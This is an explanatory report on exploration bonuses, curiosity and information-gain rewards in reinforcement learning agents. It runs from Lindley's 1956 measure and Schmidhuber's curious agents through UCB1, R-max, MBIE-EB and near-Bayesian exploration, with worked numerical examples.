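# Curiosity, exploration bonuses and information-gain drives in reinforcement learning agents

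## What exploration bonuses are and why agents need them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, the simulated surroundings of a robot, or a set of mathematics problems. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the training system adds when the agent reaches something new, something it predicted badly, or something from which it can learn how the environment works. The bonus is usually just a means of helping the agent find the task's own reward, which it may never do if it only repeats what has worked so far.

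### Rewards, discounting and the need to explore

At each step, the agent receives an observation and uses its policy, a rule based on what it has observed, to choose an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sometimes returns a reward. Extrinsic reward defines the task, such as points in a game or credit for a correct answer. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

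What counts is the sum of rewards over time, and most methods discount later ones. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small case. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. Discounting also makes exploration harder to justify, since its payoff tends to come late: at γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003.

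An agent that has found one way to earn reward can exploit it by collecting that reward again, or it can explore, giving up some reward now for the chance of finding a better source. The simplest compromise, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε. This works well enough where almost every action brings some reward (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). Epsilon-greedy fails when reward is sparse, coming only after a long and specific series of actions.

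Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence of choices leads to a reward. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so random play finds the right one about once in a million attempts. An agent that makes 100,000 attempts has roughly a 9 percent chance of finding it. With 30 choices, the odds per attempt fall to about one in a billion. An attempt that goes wrong at the last choice gets the same zero reward as one that goes wrong at the first, so failed attempts provide no difference in reward to learn from. Epsilon-greedy cannot help because no action has yet proved better than any other.

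Engineers can try to fix this by hand, adding small rewards for steps in the right direction. Aubret and colleagues object that this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in unexpected ways. In a navigation task, for example, rewarding closeness to the goal along the shortest path requires computing that path, which already solves the task. Exploration bonuses are appealing because nobody needs to know where the goal is to use them.

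### How the bonus enters training

Most methods share one formula:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The bonus is called the intrinsic reward, and β is a number that sets its weight. People fix the rule for the extrinsic reward before training begins, for instance as the score of a game or a program that checks answers, and in the standard case this rule stays the same. Another piece of software in the training system computes the intrinsic reward. After each step, it compares the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it reached with a record of earlier experience, which may be a table of visit counts or a model that predicts what happens next. The training system multiplies the resulting number by β, adds the extrinsic reward and uses the total to adjust the policy. It also updates the record, so repeating the same step will usually earn a smaller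 intrinsic reward.

Aubret and colleagues place the software that computes the bonus in an "internal part" of the agent, because the bonus depends on the agent's own history. This can mislead, because the policy does not compute the bonus and need not observe it. When training ends, the computation normally stops, and the policy goes on acting without the bonus or the task reward.

Choosing β takes judgement, because a tiny value has little effect on the agent's behaviour and a large one may lead it to collect bonuses and neglect the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the weight so that it can shrink during training. They warn that a persistent bonus can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the original task, because adding the bonus effectively changes the task.

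An exploration bonus can only exploit structure that the environment already has, so how much it helps depends on the task. Suppose the 20 choices in the earlier example form a corridor, and each wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An ideal explorer would return to the furthest point it had reached and try an untried option there. It would need at most 21 attempts, because each failure would rule out one wrong choice. A real agent needs more because its policy changes only gradually. If each of the million sequences instead led to a separate ending, with no hints along the way, seeking novelty would only prevent repeats, and the search would still take half a million attempts on average.

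In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues gave twelve people a task much like the corridor. Each of ten images came with four buttons. At seven of the images, one button led onward, one changed nothing and two led to one of three trap images. Random pressing would take about 10,000 actions to reach the goal image. The participants took 118 on average the first time, although they had no sign along the way that they were getting closer. Novelty-seeking explained their choices better than the other exploration strategies that the researchers compared, including surprise-seeking. The sample is small, and the design favours novelty-seeking. Participants keep falling into the traps, which soon become familiar, so the images they have seen least are the ones nearest the goal. The same strategy would waste time in an environment where the unvisited areas contain nothing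 useful.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

Novelty is how rarely the agent has met a state or observation before. Surprise, or prediction error, is how badly the agent's model predicted what it observed. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that researchers often use the two words interchangeably, though detecting novelty requires a memory of past experience and detecting surprise requires an expectation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, someone who knows that a flatmate has sent the fridge for repair comes home to a kitchen that looks novel but not surprising. Their experiment also included events that were surprising but not novel. Halfway through, they swapped the positions of two images, so participants saw familiar pictures in places where they did not expect them.

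Novelty and surprise can both be measured as −log p. For novelty, Xu and colleagues take p to be roughly the share of all steps so far on which a state has appeared. After 100 steps of their task, an image that has not yet appeared scores 4.7 (in natural logarithms) and one that has appeared 40 times scores 1.0. For surprise, p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the outcome in that situation. With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3. Many agents instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state. This is nearly the same measure, because when prediction errors are modeled as Gaussian noise with unit variance, −log p (in natural logarithms) equals half the squared error plus a constant.

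Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in this case the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before. Psychologists call this "Bayesian surprise", an unfortunate name because an outcome can be very surprising and teach the agent nothing.

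Suppose an agent tosses a coin that it knows is fair. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so every toss, from the first to the thousandth, carries 1 bit of surprise. But the agent learns nothing new about the coin from any toss, so the information gain is always zero.

The second coin is biased 90:10, and the agent considers it equally likely that the bias favours heads or tails. Before the first toss it still gives heads a probability of 1/2 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so the first toss again carries 1 bit of surprise. But suppose it lands heads. The agent's belief that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its uncertainty about the bias was 1 bit and is now 0.47 bits, since

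−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The toss has therefore yielded about 0.53 bits of information, and by symmetry tails would have yielded the same. Later tosses yield less on average:

| Toss | Fair coin: average surprise | Fair coin: average information | Biased coin: average surprise | Biased coin: average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Second | 1 bit | 0 | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
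| Third | 1 bit | 0 | 0.59 bits | 0.12 bits |
| After very many | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits | almost 0 |

In every row, the biased coin's average surprise exceeds its average information by 0.47 bits. This difference is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no amount of data removes. Even an agent that knows the bias cannot be sure how the next toss will land. The information column measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. All the uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, while a little over half of the uncertainty about the biased coin's first toss is epistemic.

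Each kind of bonus would therefore treat the coins differently. A novelty bonus based on counts would fade at about the same rate for both coins as the agent saw more tosses. A surprise bonus would keep rewarding tosses of either coin forever, and would reward the fair one more. This leads to the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent is drawn to endless, unlearnable randomness. An information-gain bonus would give no reward for the fair coin and, on average, a total of 1 bit for the biased one, which is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) illustrates this with an agent that sits in the dark and soon predicts everything, and another that faces a screen of white noise and can predict almost nothing. In ordinary information theory, the darkness carries almost no information and the noise carries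 the most, but Schmidhuber counts both as boring because neither leaves the agent anything to learn.

Two common definitions of information gain can give different bonuses for the same observation. Suppose that the biased coin lands heads and then tails. The tails carries 2.5 bits of surprise and returns the agent to even odds on the two biases, so its uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits. Caron and colleagues define the bonus as the reduction in uncertainty, which makes it negative for this toss. Under Aubret and colleagues' definition, the change in beliefs, it is 0.74 bits. Both definitions give the same average before the toss, so they favor the same experiments. They differ when evidence overturns mistaken confidence, and in that case the second seems the more sensible one to reward after the fact.

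In theory, information gain looks like the right thing to reward, and Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) adds some experimental support, reporting more thorough exploration with information gain than with novelty, both in small environments and with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world. However, information gain is usually hard to compute. The calculation takes one line for two hypotheses about a coin, but a neural network that predicts video frames has far too many possible settings for an agent to keep exact probabilities over all of them, so practical methods approximate the information gain.

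*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) derives novelty and surprise from one family of measures and treats them as points on a continuous spectrum rather than as separate things. The formulas above make this somewhat plausible, since both depend on how improbable a state is, and they differ in whether that probability takes the preceding state and action into account. The distinction still matters because the same state can score very differently on each. An image that has appeared on 40 of the first 100 steps scores only 1.0 for novelty, but if it then appears where the agent's model gave it a probability of 1 in 100, it scores 4.6 for surprise (both in natural logarithms).

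### Three things called curiosity

Researchers describe agents trained in this way as curious, but "curiosity" can mean at least three things. It can mean the term β × intrinsic reward, a number that exists only in the training system. It can mean the finished policy's behaviour, such as opening doors, reading files or testing what a button does. It can also mean that the agent values acquiring information for its own sake, whether or not the information serves its task. In this report, "curiosity drive" refers to this last disposition.

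Either of the first two can easily occur without the other. A bonus may help an agent find the exit of a maze but leave no trace in the final policy, under which the agent walks straight to the exit and looks at nothing else. An agent that has never received a bonus may still learn to consult a map before it moves, because doing so helps it reach the goal more often. This is instrumental information-seeking, which means gathering information because it helps to reach some other goal.

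Telling the second from the third is harder. Aubret and colleagues borrow an example from psychology: one student does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting, and a classmate does it for the grade. Someone who sees only the finished homework can't tell which student is which, though their behavior would presumably differ if the school stopped giving grades. Psychologists call the first student's attitude intrinsic motivation, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted the term for their bonuses. For the student, the term describes why he works, but for an agent it describes how the training system calculates a reward, which leaves open what, if anything, the resulting policy values.

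The formula for an information bonus doesn't settle whether curiosity in the first sense, a term in the training reward, produces curiosity in the third, a desire for information. Training makes rewarded actions more probable, and more than one kind of policy could produce the same actions while the bonus lasts. One kind explores only where exploring has tended to earn reward. Another treats finding things out as worthwhile in itself, and would keep exploring after the bonus was gone and the task was complete.

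## 1956–2010: rewarding an agent for surprise and for learning

The idea of measuring what an observation teaches comes from statistics. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of how much an experimenter should expect to learn from an experiment before running it. If θ is the unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin, and x is the result, the measure is

I = H[p(θ)] − Eₓ H[p(θ | x)]

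p(θ) stands for the experimenter's beliefs before seeing the result x, and p(θ | x) for the beliefs afterward. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and Eₓ is the average over possible results, weighted by their probability. For the first toss of the coin with a 90:10 bias, I is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier table.

Lindley proved that I is never negative and that repeating an experiment yields less and less information on average. He meant the measure for scientists who want knowledge rather than a decision, so it doesn't depend on how the information will be used. An experiment that settles a trivial question scores as high as one that settles an important question if both remove the same amount of uncertainty. Later theorists studied ideal agents whose only reward is this measure, and such agents would have no reason to prefer useful facts.

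At about the same time, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne was asking why people and animals explore. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) summarises his answer as a list of properties that an animal detects by comparing what it perceives with its memories and expectations. The list includes novelty, surprisingness and conflict, which arises when something prompts incompatible responses, such as approaching a strange dog and backing away from it. Conflict is greatest when the competing responses are strong and nearly equal. Berlyne thought that attraction to a stimulus follows an inverted U, with too little stimulation causing boredom and too much causing discomfort, but the inverted U alone does not determine where the peak lies for a particular learner.

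Berlyne also separated specific exploration, which seeks a particular piece of information, from diversive exploration, which relieves boredom. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that Berlyne thought relieving boredom had motives quite different from curiosity. Boredom was still central to the first curious machines.

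### A model, a controller and boredom

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, designed an agent with a model that predicts observations and a controller that chooses actions. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains the principle, which works as a loop:

1. The controller receives an observation and chooses an action.
2. The model uses the observation and the action to predict what comes next.
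3. The environment returns the actual observation, and the controller receives a reward that grows with the model's error.
4. Training adjusts the model to make smaller errors and the controller to provoke larger ones.

If the controller presses a switch and the model fails to predict that a lamp will come on, the reward is large. After a few presses, the model predicts the lamp correctly, the reward shrinks, and the controller tries something else. Schmidhuber called this boredom. It results from the model's learning and needs no separate mechanism.

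In the 1990 version, the model also learned to predict its own error, and the controller learned to choose actions that would increase the predicted error. The controller could therefore seek out situations where the model was likely to fail, instead of only repeating actions that had led to errors before. It learned from curiosity rewards in the same way as from task rewards. This design assumes that a large error is a sign of something to learn, and Schmidhuber calls that assumption optimistic in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010).

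### From error to improvement

Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors fails where the world is random, because the errors there never go away. It also sends the agent to the hardest things first. Some parts of an environment are learnable but still too complex for the model, and an agent that starts with the easy parts will usually learn faster.

Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to reward the fall in the model's prediction error. For example, as a model learns to predict a lamp's brightness, its squared error might start at 1 and halve with each visit. For a flickering light that shows +1 or −1 at random, the best prediction is always 0, which leaves a squared error of 1 every time.

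| Visit | Lamp: error | Lamp: improvement | Flickering light: error | Flickering light: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Total over 10 visits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction error gets more reward from the flickering light than from the lamp on every visit after the first. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions gets nothing from the light and a total of 1 from the lamp, after which the lamp gives no more reward. The 1991 paper therefore answered the noisy-TV problem in principle, though researchers were still working on practical versions after 2018. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes this change of reward as a move from "what surprises the agent" to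 "what the agent is coming to understand".

The difficulty is in measuring the improvement. Schmidhuber added a confidence module, C, which learns to predict how large the model's error will be in each situation. The total reward is then

r = extrinsic reward + (C before learning from the observation − C after)

If C predicted an error of 0.50 before the update and predicts 0.25 after it, the agent receives a reward of 0.25. If the predicted error rises, the model seems to have become less reliable, and the reward is negative.

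Another version replaces C with a network that predicts how the model's output will change as the model learns, and uses the size of this predicted change as the reward. Suppose each flash of the random light pushes the model's prediction up or down by 0.1. The ups and downs cancel, so the network learns to predict an average change of about zero, and the agent gets almost no reward from the light. If the system took the size of each change before averaging, the average would be 0.1 and the noisy-TV problem would return.

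Schmidhuber tested the approach in a simulated world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly governed by fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. He compared the agent only with random exploration, not with the 1990 design, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error. He also measured the quality of the model, not the agent's success at a task.

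Rewards for improvement also change over time. The reward in any one place disappears as the model learns it, so the controller's estimate of the place's value keeps going out of date. Schmidhuber says this caused no problem in the small 1991 environment, where the agent continually updated its estimates, but standard reinforcement learning methods do not guarantee the best behaviour when rewards change like this.

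### Information gain and compression

In a random environment, squared error is a crude measure of what a model knows, since the best the model can do is get the probabilities right. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore used a different reward in 1995. Their agent estimates the probability of each possible next state, and its reward is proportional to how far an observation shifts those estimates:

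r ∝ Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The agent estimates the probabilities by counting, and starts as if it had already seen each state once. If its first action leads to A, its estimate for A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a divergence of 0.08 bits. After it has reached each state 50 times, reaching A again moves the estimate only from 0.500 to 0.505, a divergence of 0.00007 bits.

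The 1995 reward differs slightly from Lindley's measure because it compares predictions of the next event rather than beliefs about θ. When the 90:10 coin first lands heads, beliefs about its bias shift by 0.53 bits. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.82, a shift of only 0.32 bits. But an agent can store a table of predictions without listing every hypothesis about how the world works. Schmidhuber reports that this agent, too, did better than random exploration.

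Counting misses some patterns entirely. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical test, so an agent that only kept frequencies would soon treat them as noise, although a short program can compute them all. Schmidhuber's later theory therefore measures learning by compression. Let h be the agent's whole history, including the latest observation, and let C(p, h) now stand for the number of bits needed to store the model p together with everything in h that it gets wrong. The intrinsic reward is

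r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Suppose the history is a string of 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s. The old model captures no pattern in it, so storing the string takes 1,000 bits. If the new model stores the rule in 20 bits and makes no errors, the reward is 980. Further alternating bits then bring almost no reward. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) uses the word "discovery" only for unusually large gains of this kind.

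The formula compares the old and new models on the same history so that a change in the data isn't mistaken for a change in the model. Using the whole history also means that the agent earns little reward for learning something new if its model forgets as much as it learns. However, each test takes longer as the history grows, and the agents that Schmidhuber's group built checked only parts of it. The ideal version of the formula cannot be computed, because no program can find the shortest description of every possible set of data.

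One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how an agent can learn a lasting rule from rewards that all fade. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. Reopening a red box soon earns no reward, but the agent can learn from the colours that an unopened red box is likely to be rewarding, so it seeks them out.

Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber also built agents with two opposing modules that proposed experiments and bet on the results. When their predictions differed, the agent ran the experiment and the loser passed some of its intrinsic reward to the winner. Each module gained by finding things that the other could not yet predict. He argues that the same principle accounts for science, art, music and humour. The experiments he cites support the much narrower claim that these rewards can make exploration more efficient than random search and help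 an agent reach external rewards sooner.

### Learning progress in a robot

In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tried learning progress on a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bite and swipe with a paw, and the toys around it reacted differently to these actions. The robot received no task and no external reward.

A robot that only compares its recent errors with its earlier ones can mistake a change of activity for learning. If it watches the flickering light and then turns to a blank wall, its error falls from 1 to 0, although it has learned nothing. To avoid this, Oudeyer and his colleagues divided the robot's experience into regions, each containing similar combinations of perceptions and actions. The robot began with a single region. Once a region had collected a set number of examples, the program split it in two, choosing the split that made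 the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. Each region had its own predictor and error record.

Learning progress in a region was the average error over an earlier stretch of examples minus the average error over a recent one. If the average fell from 0.40 to 0.25, progress was 0.15. The robot usually chose the action it expected to fall in the region with the most progress, but sometimes acted at random so that it could notice new opportunities.

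The robot began with random movements, then practised single actions with little regard for what was in front of it, and later aimed its bites and swipes at the toys that responded to them. Nobody had programmed this order. A simulated robot in the same study provided a cleaner test of how unpredictability affects behaviour. The pitch of the sound it made determined whether a toy jumped to it, stood still or moved at random. The simulated robot first concentrated on the jumping toy, whose distance was easiest to predict, and then on the stationary one. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move unpredictably.

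These results fit the inverted U that Berlyne described, and they suggest that it peaks where the learner is improving fastest. The resemblance to an infant's development is looser, because the researchers had already chosen a few actions and simple things to predict. A robot that had to work out how to divide up raw camera images would face a much harder problem.

### Specific curiosity

Learning progress still leaves out much of what people usually mean by curiosity. A reader of a detective novel who wonders how a dark stain got on a wall wants a particular answer and reads on to find it. Once the reader knows the answer, they have no reason to return to the same page. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) object in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* that intrinsic rewards work differently, because rewarding an agent for reaching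 a situation encourages it to return to that situation or a similar one.

This criticism is only partly fair to the designs of the 1990s. Their rewards fade as the agent learns, and the agent in the world of boxes moves on to a new box. But that agent is rewarded for whatever improves its model, and the design doesn't represent a question for it to answer. Ady and colleagues describe specific curiosity as having an object that the learner can think about without knowing it, such as how the stain got there. The learner can then plan how to find out, and stops when it has the answer.

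Their prototype is an agent in an 11-by-11 grid. Visiting the centre makes it "curious" about a randomly chosen square near the top. The agent then follows a temporary set of values straight to that square, and the program erases those values when the agent arrives. The agent also has lasting values, which shape where it goes when it is not curious. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps each, the centre gained the most lasting value, while the squares that satisfied the agent's curiosity gained little.

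The researchers programmed which square would raise a question and where the answer would be, so the agent never had to notice a gap in its knowledge. The preference for the centre also follows fairly directly from the learning rule. The temporary values are zero at the target and negative elsewhere. The rule subtracts them when it updates the lasting values, so squares on the way to an answer gain lasting value. Ady and colleagues present the agent only as a proof of concept.

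Researchers disagree about whether machine curiosity should take this form. Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word for systems that choose actions by how much they expect those actions to improve a model of the environment, which is close to the 1991 definition. Ady and colleagues want an agent that stops searching once it has its answer. Their agent then looks for another question, and it learns to head more and more directly for the square where the next search begins.

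## 1990–2009: counting visits, and proofs that the bonus works

Schmidhuber's curious agents explored faster than random ones in his tests, but he had no proof that they would do well elsewhere. Researchers found such proofs for a simpler method, which counts how often the agent has tried each action. The agent assumes that actions it has rarely tried are good, so it tries them. It then either gets the reward it expected or learns that the action is worse than it assumed and lowers its estimate. This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

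Unlike optimism, pessimism doesn't correct itself, because an agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad will avoid it and so never collect the evidence that would change its estimate.

### UCB1

The simplest case is a row of slot machines, or arms, each with an unknown average payout. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a rule called UCB1, short for upper confidence bound. The agent pulls each arm once, and after that always pulls the arm with the highest index:

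index of arm j = average reward from j + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here n is the total number of pulls so far and nⱼ is the number of pulls of arm j. Suppose that after 12 pulls, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 10 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.4 over 2.

A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 12 / 10) ≈ 1.30

B: 0.4 + √(2 ln 12 / 2) ≈ 1.98

The agent pulls B, although A has given a higher average reward. If B then gives no reward three times in a row, its average drops to 0.16 and its index to 1.20. A's index has by then risen to 1.34, so the agent returns to A.

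Rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so B's true average can't be 1.98. The index is a deliberately generous upper limit. For any given number of pulls of an arm, the chance that the arm's true average exceeds its index is at most 1/n⁴, or about 1 in 20,000 when n is 12.

Regret is the reward that an agent loses on average by not always pulling the best arm. Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's regret after any number of pulls n is at most

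8 Σ (ln n / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between the average payout of the best arm and that of arm i, and both sums run over the worse arms. The theorem assumes that rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that each arm's average never changes. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, under mild conditions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, so only the constants leave room for improvement.

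Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε does much worse in the long run. Suppose the two arms have true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent picks an arm at random 10 percent of the time. It pulls the worse arm on at least 5 percent of its turns, so over a million pulls it loses at least 10,000 in expected reward, while UCB1 loses at most about 553. After only 10,000 pulls, however, epsilon-greedy's minimum loss is 100 and UCB1's maximum is 369, so the theorem doesn't show that UCB1 is better over short runs.

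In experiments by Auer and colleagues, a version of epsilon-greedy whose ε shrinks as 1/n did best on most problems when they tuned it to each one, but it deteriorated quickly when they tuned it badly. A modified UCB1 that accounts for how much each arm's rewards vary did substantially better than the original, but they could not prove a bound for it.

### Planning a route to the unknown

In a problem with many states, the action most worth trying may be available only in a state many steps away, so the agent has to plan how to get there. Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward.

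In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) add an imaginary state to the agent's model that gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, forever. At first, every action in the model leads to this state. The agent computes the best plan for the next T steps under this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a particular state often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the outcome frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

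In the corridor of 20 choices from the first section, an action always has the same effect, so one try is enough to learn it. With a threshold of one try, R-max would match that section's ideal explorer, which needs at most 21 attempts.

The proof rests on what Brafman and Tennenholtz call the implicit explore or exploit lemma. Suppose first that the model is accurate for every action the agent has tried often enough. In the model, all other actions lead to the maximum reward, so the model's best plan is worth at least as much in the model as the best real plan is worth in reality. If following the model's plan is unlikely to lead the agent to an action it has tried too few times, the agent receives close to what the model predicts, and is therefore close to the optimum. Otherwise, it has a good chance of trying such an action and learning from it. For any margin α, either the agent's average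 reward is within α of the optimum, or its chance of trying such an action in the next T steps is at least α/Rmax. The number of actions to learn about is finite, so this learning must eventually end. A second lemma allows for small errors in the model.

The resulting theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max achieves an average reward within 2ε of the best possible, in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. T is the time the best policy needs for its average reward to settle near its long-run value. The theorem assumes that the agent always recognises its current state and knows Rmax beforehand. It also covers games against an opponent who tries to stop the agent from learning. The opponent can do this only by keeping the agent among familiar actions, where the agent's model is accurate and it already plays well.

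A polynomial number of tries can still be enormous. With 20 states, T = 20, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula in the algorithm requires trying each action about 4 trillion times in each state. Anyone who runs R-max therefore has to choose a far lower threshold, and the proof then no longer applies. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a later algorithm called V-MAX, report that R-max performs poorly in practice because its early exploration within each state is random. Until an action reaches the threshold, the agent ignores where that action has led.

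### A bonus of β/√n

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, replace the threshold with a bonus that fades gradually. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, estimates the value Q of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

R̂ is the average reward the agent has observed for taking action a in state s, P̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried a in s. The value of the next state includes the bonuses available from it, so a large bonus in a distant room also raises the value of the steps that lead there. The bonus uses a square root because the typical error of an average over n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

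Strehl and Littman prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, that number is at most

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Their proof assumes finite numbers of both, rewards between 0 and 1, a suitably large β, and an agent that always knows its state. It doesn't say when the bad steps will occur, because the agent may reach some part of the environment for the first time very late.

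In the theorem, near-optimal also means close to the best the agent could do from its current state. Suppose its first action leads permanently into one of two regions, one with high rewards and one with low rewards. An agent that enters the low-reward region and then acts as well as possible there counts as near-optimal from then on. The guarantee is therefore little reassurance when mistakes are irreversible, and an optimistic agent is especially likely to make such mistakes because it has to try actions to find out that they are bad.

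This bound is about the same as the best known one for R-max, so it isn't a reason to prefer MBIE-EB. Strehl and Littman argue that methods like theirs need fewer samples when some actions are clearly worse than others, because the agent can drop a bad action early instead of trying it the full number of times.

### The agent that needs no bonus

Optimism is a rule of thumb for deciding how much to explore, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent calculates how much to explore. It starts with probabilities for the ways its environment might work and chooses actions to maximise expected reward, taking into account how each observation will change its beliefs and later choices.

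Suppose arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. With one pull left, B is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent pulls A. With two pulls left, pulling A twice earns 1.2. Pulling B first earns 0.5 on average. The agent can then stay with B if it paid 1 or switch to A for 0.6 if it paid 0, so the second pull earns 0.8 on average. The total is 1.3, so the agent tries B.

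By Lindley's measure, pulling B yields 1 bit of information in both cases. An agent that valued only information would pull B even on the last turn, when it could no longer use what it learned. The Bayes-optimal agent seeks information only as a means to reward, so it explores exactly as much as its expected reward justifies, given its initial beliefs.

The same reasoning extends to many states. If b stands for the agent's beliefs, the value of being in state s with those beliefs is

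V(b, s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | b, s, a) V(b′, s′)]

where b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing the action lead to s′. The difficulty is that the agent must plan over every set of beliefs it might come to hold as well as every state it might reach. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are 4²⁰ possible histories over 20 steps, or about a trillion. Some of them lead to the same beliefs, but the beliefs themselves become more complicated as states and actions are added. Exact calculation is practical only in special cases, such as slot machines, for which the Gittins index gives the optimal choice.

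Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, approximate this agent by planning as if its beliefs will never change. They replace b′ with b in the equation and add a bonus of β/(1 + n) to make up for the value of learning that this leaves out. The count n includes any imaginary observations that represent the agent's initial beliefs. The bonus shrinks this fast because one more observation can change the estimated probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a similar reward in 1995, but theirs was based on the change that actually occurred, while Kolter and Ng's is based on a limit on the possible change, set before the observation.

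With β = 1, the two bonuses fade as follows:

| Times tried | β/√n | β/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Kolter and Ng prove that, with high probability, their agent performs within ε of the Bayes-optimal agent on all but a polynomial number of steps. Their bound on that number grows linearly with the number of states |S|, up to a logarithmic factor, while the bound for MBIE-EB grows with |S|². The theorem assumes discrete states, a fixed planning horizon of H steps and a particular count-based representation of beliefs. The bound is smaller because matching a Bayes-optimal agent is easier than finding the best policy, which a Bayes-optimal agent with misleading initial beliefs may itself miss.

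They also prove that any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can make an agent permanently miss the best policy. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, and another always gives slightly less than 3/4. After a run of bad luck, the first arm's average plus its bonus may fall below the second arm's known reward. The agent then switches to the second arm and learns nothing more about the first, so it never switches back. In their example, this happens with probability at least 0.15, although the loss per pull is small.

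In Kolter and Ng's simulation of a chain of five states, the agent with the faster-fading bonus still collected more reward than MBIE-EB. It did best with β = 2.5, whereas the theorem required 2H², which is 72 for their horizon of six steps. They stress that the problem is too small for a serious comparison, but say theoretical values of β are commonly much too large in practice.

### A bonus that never ends

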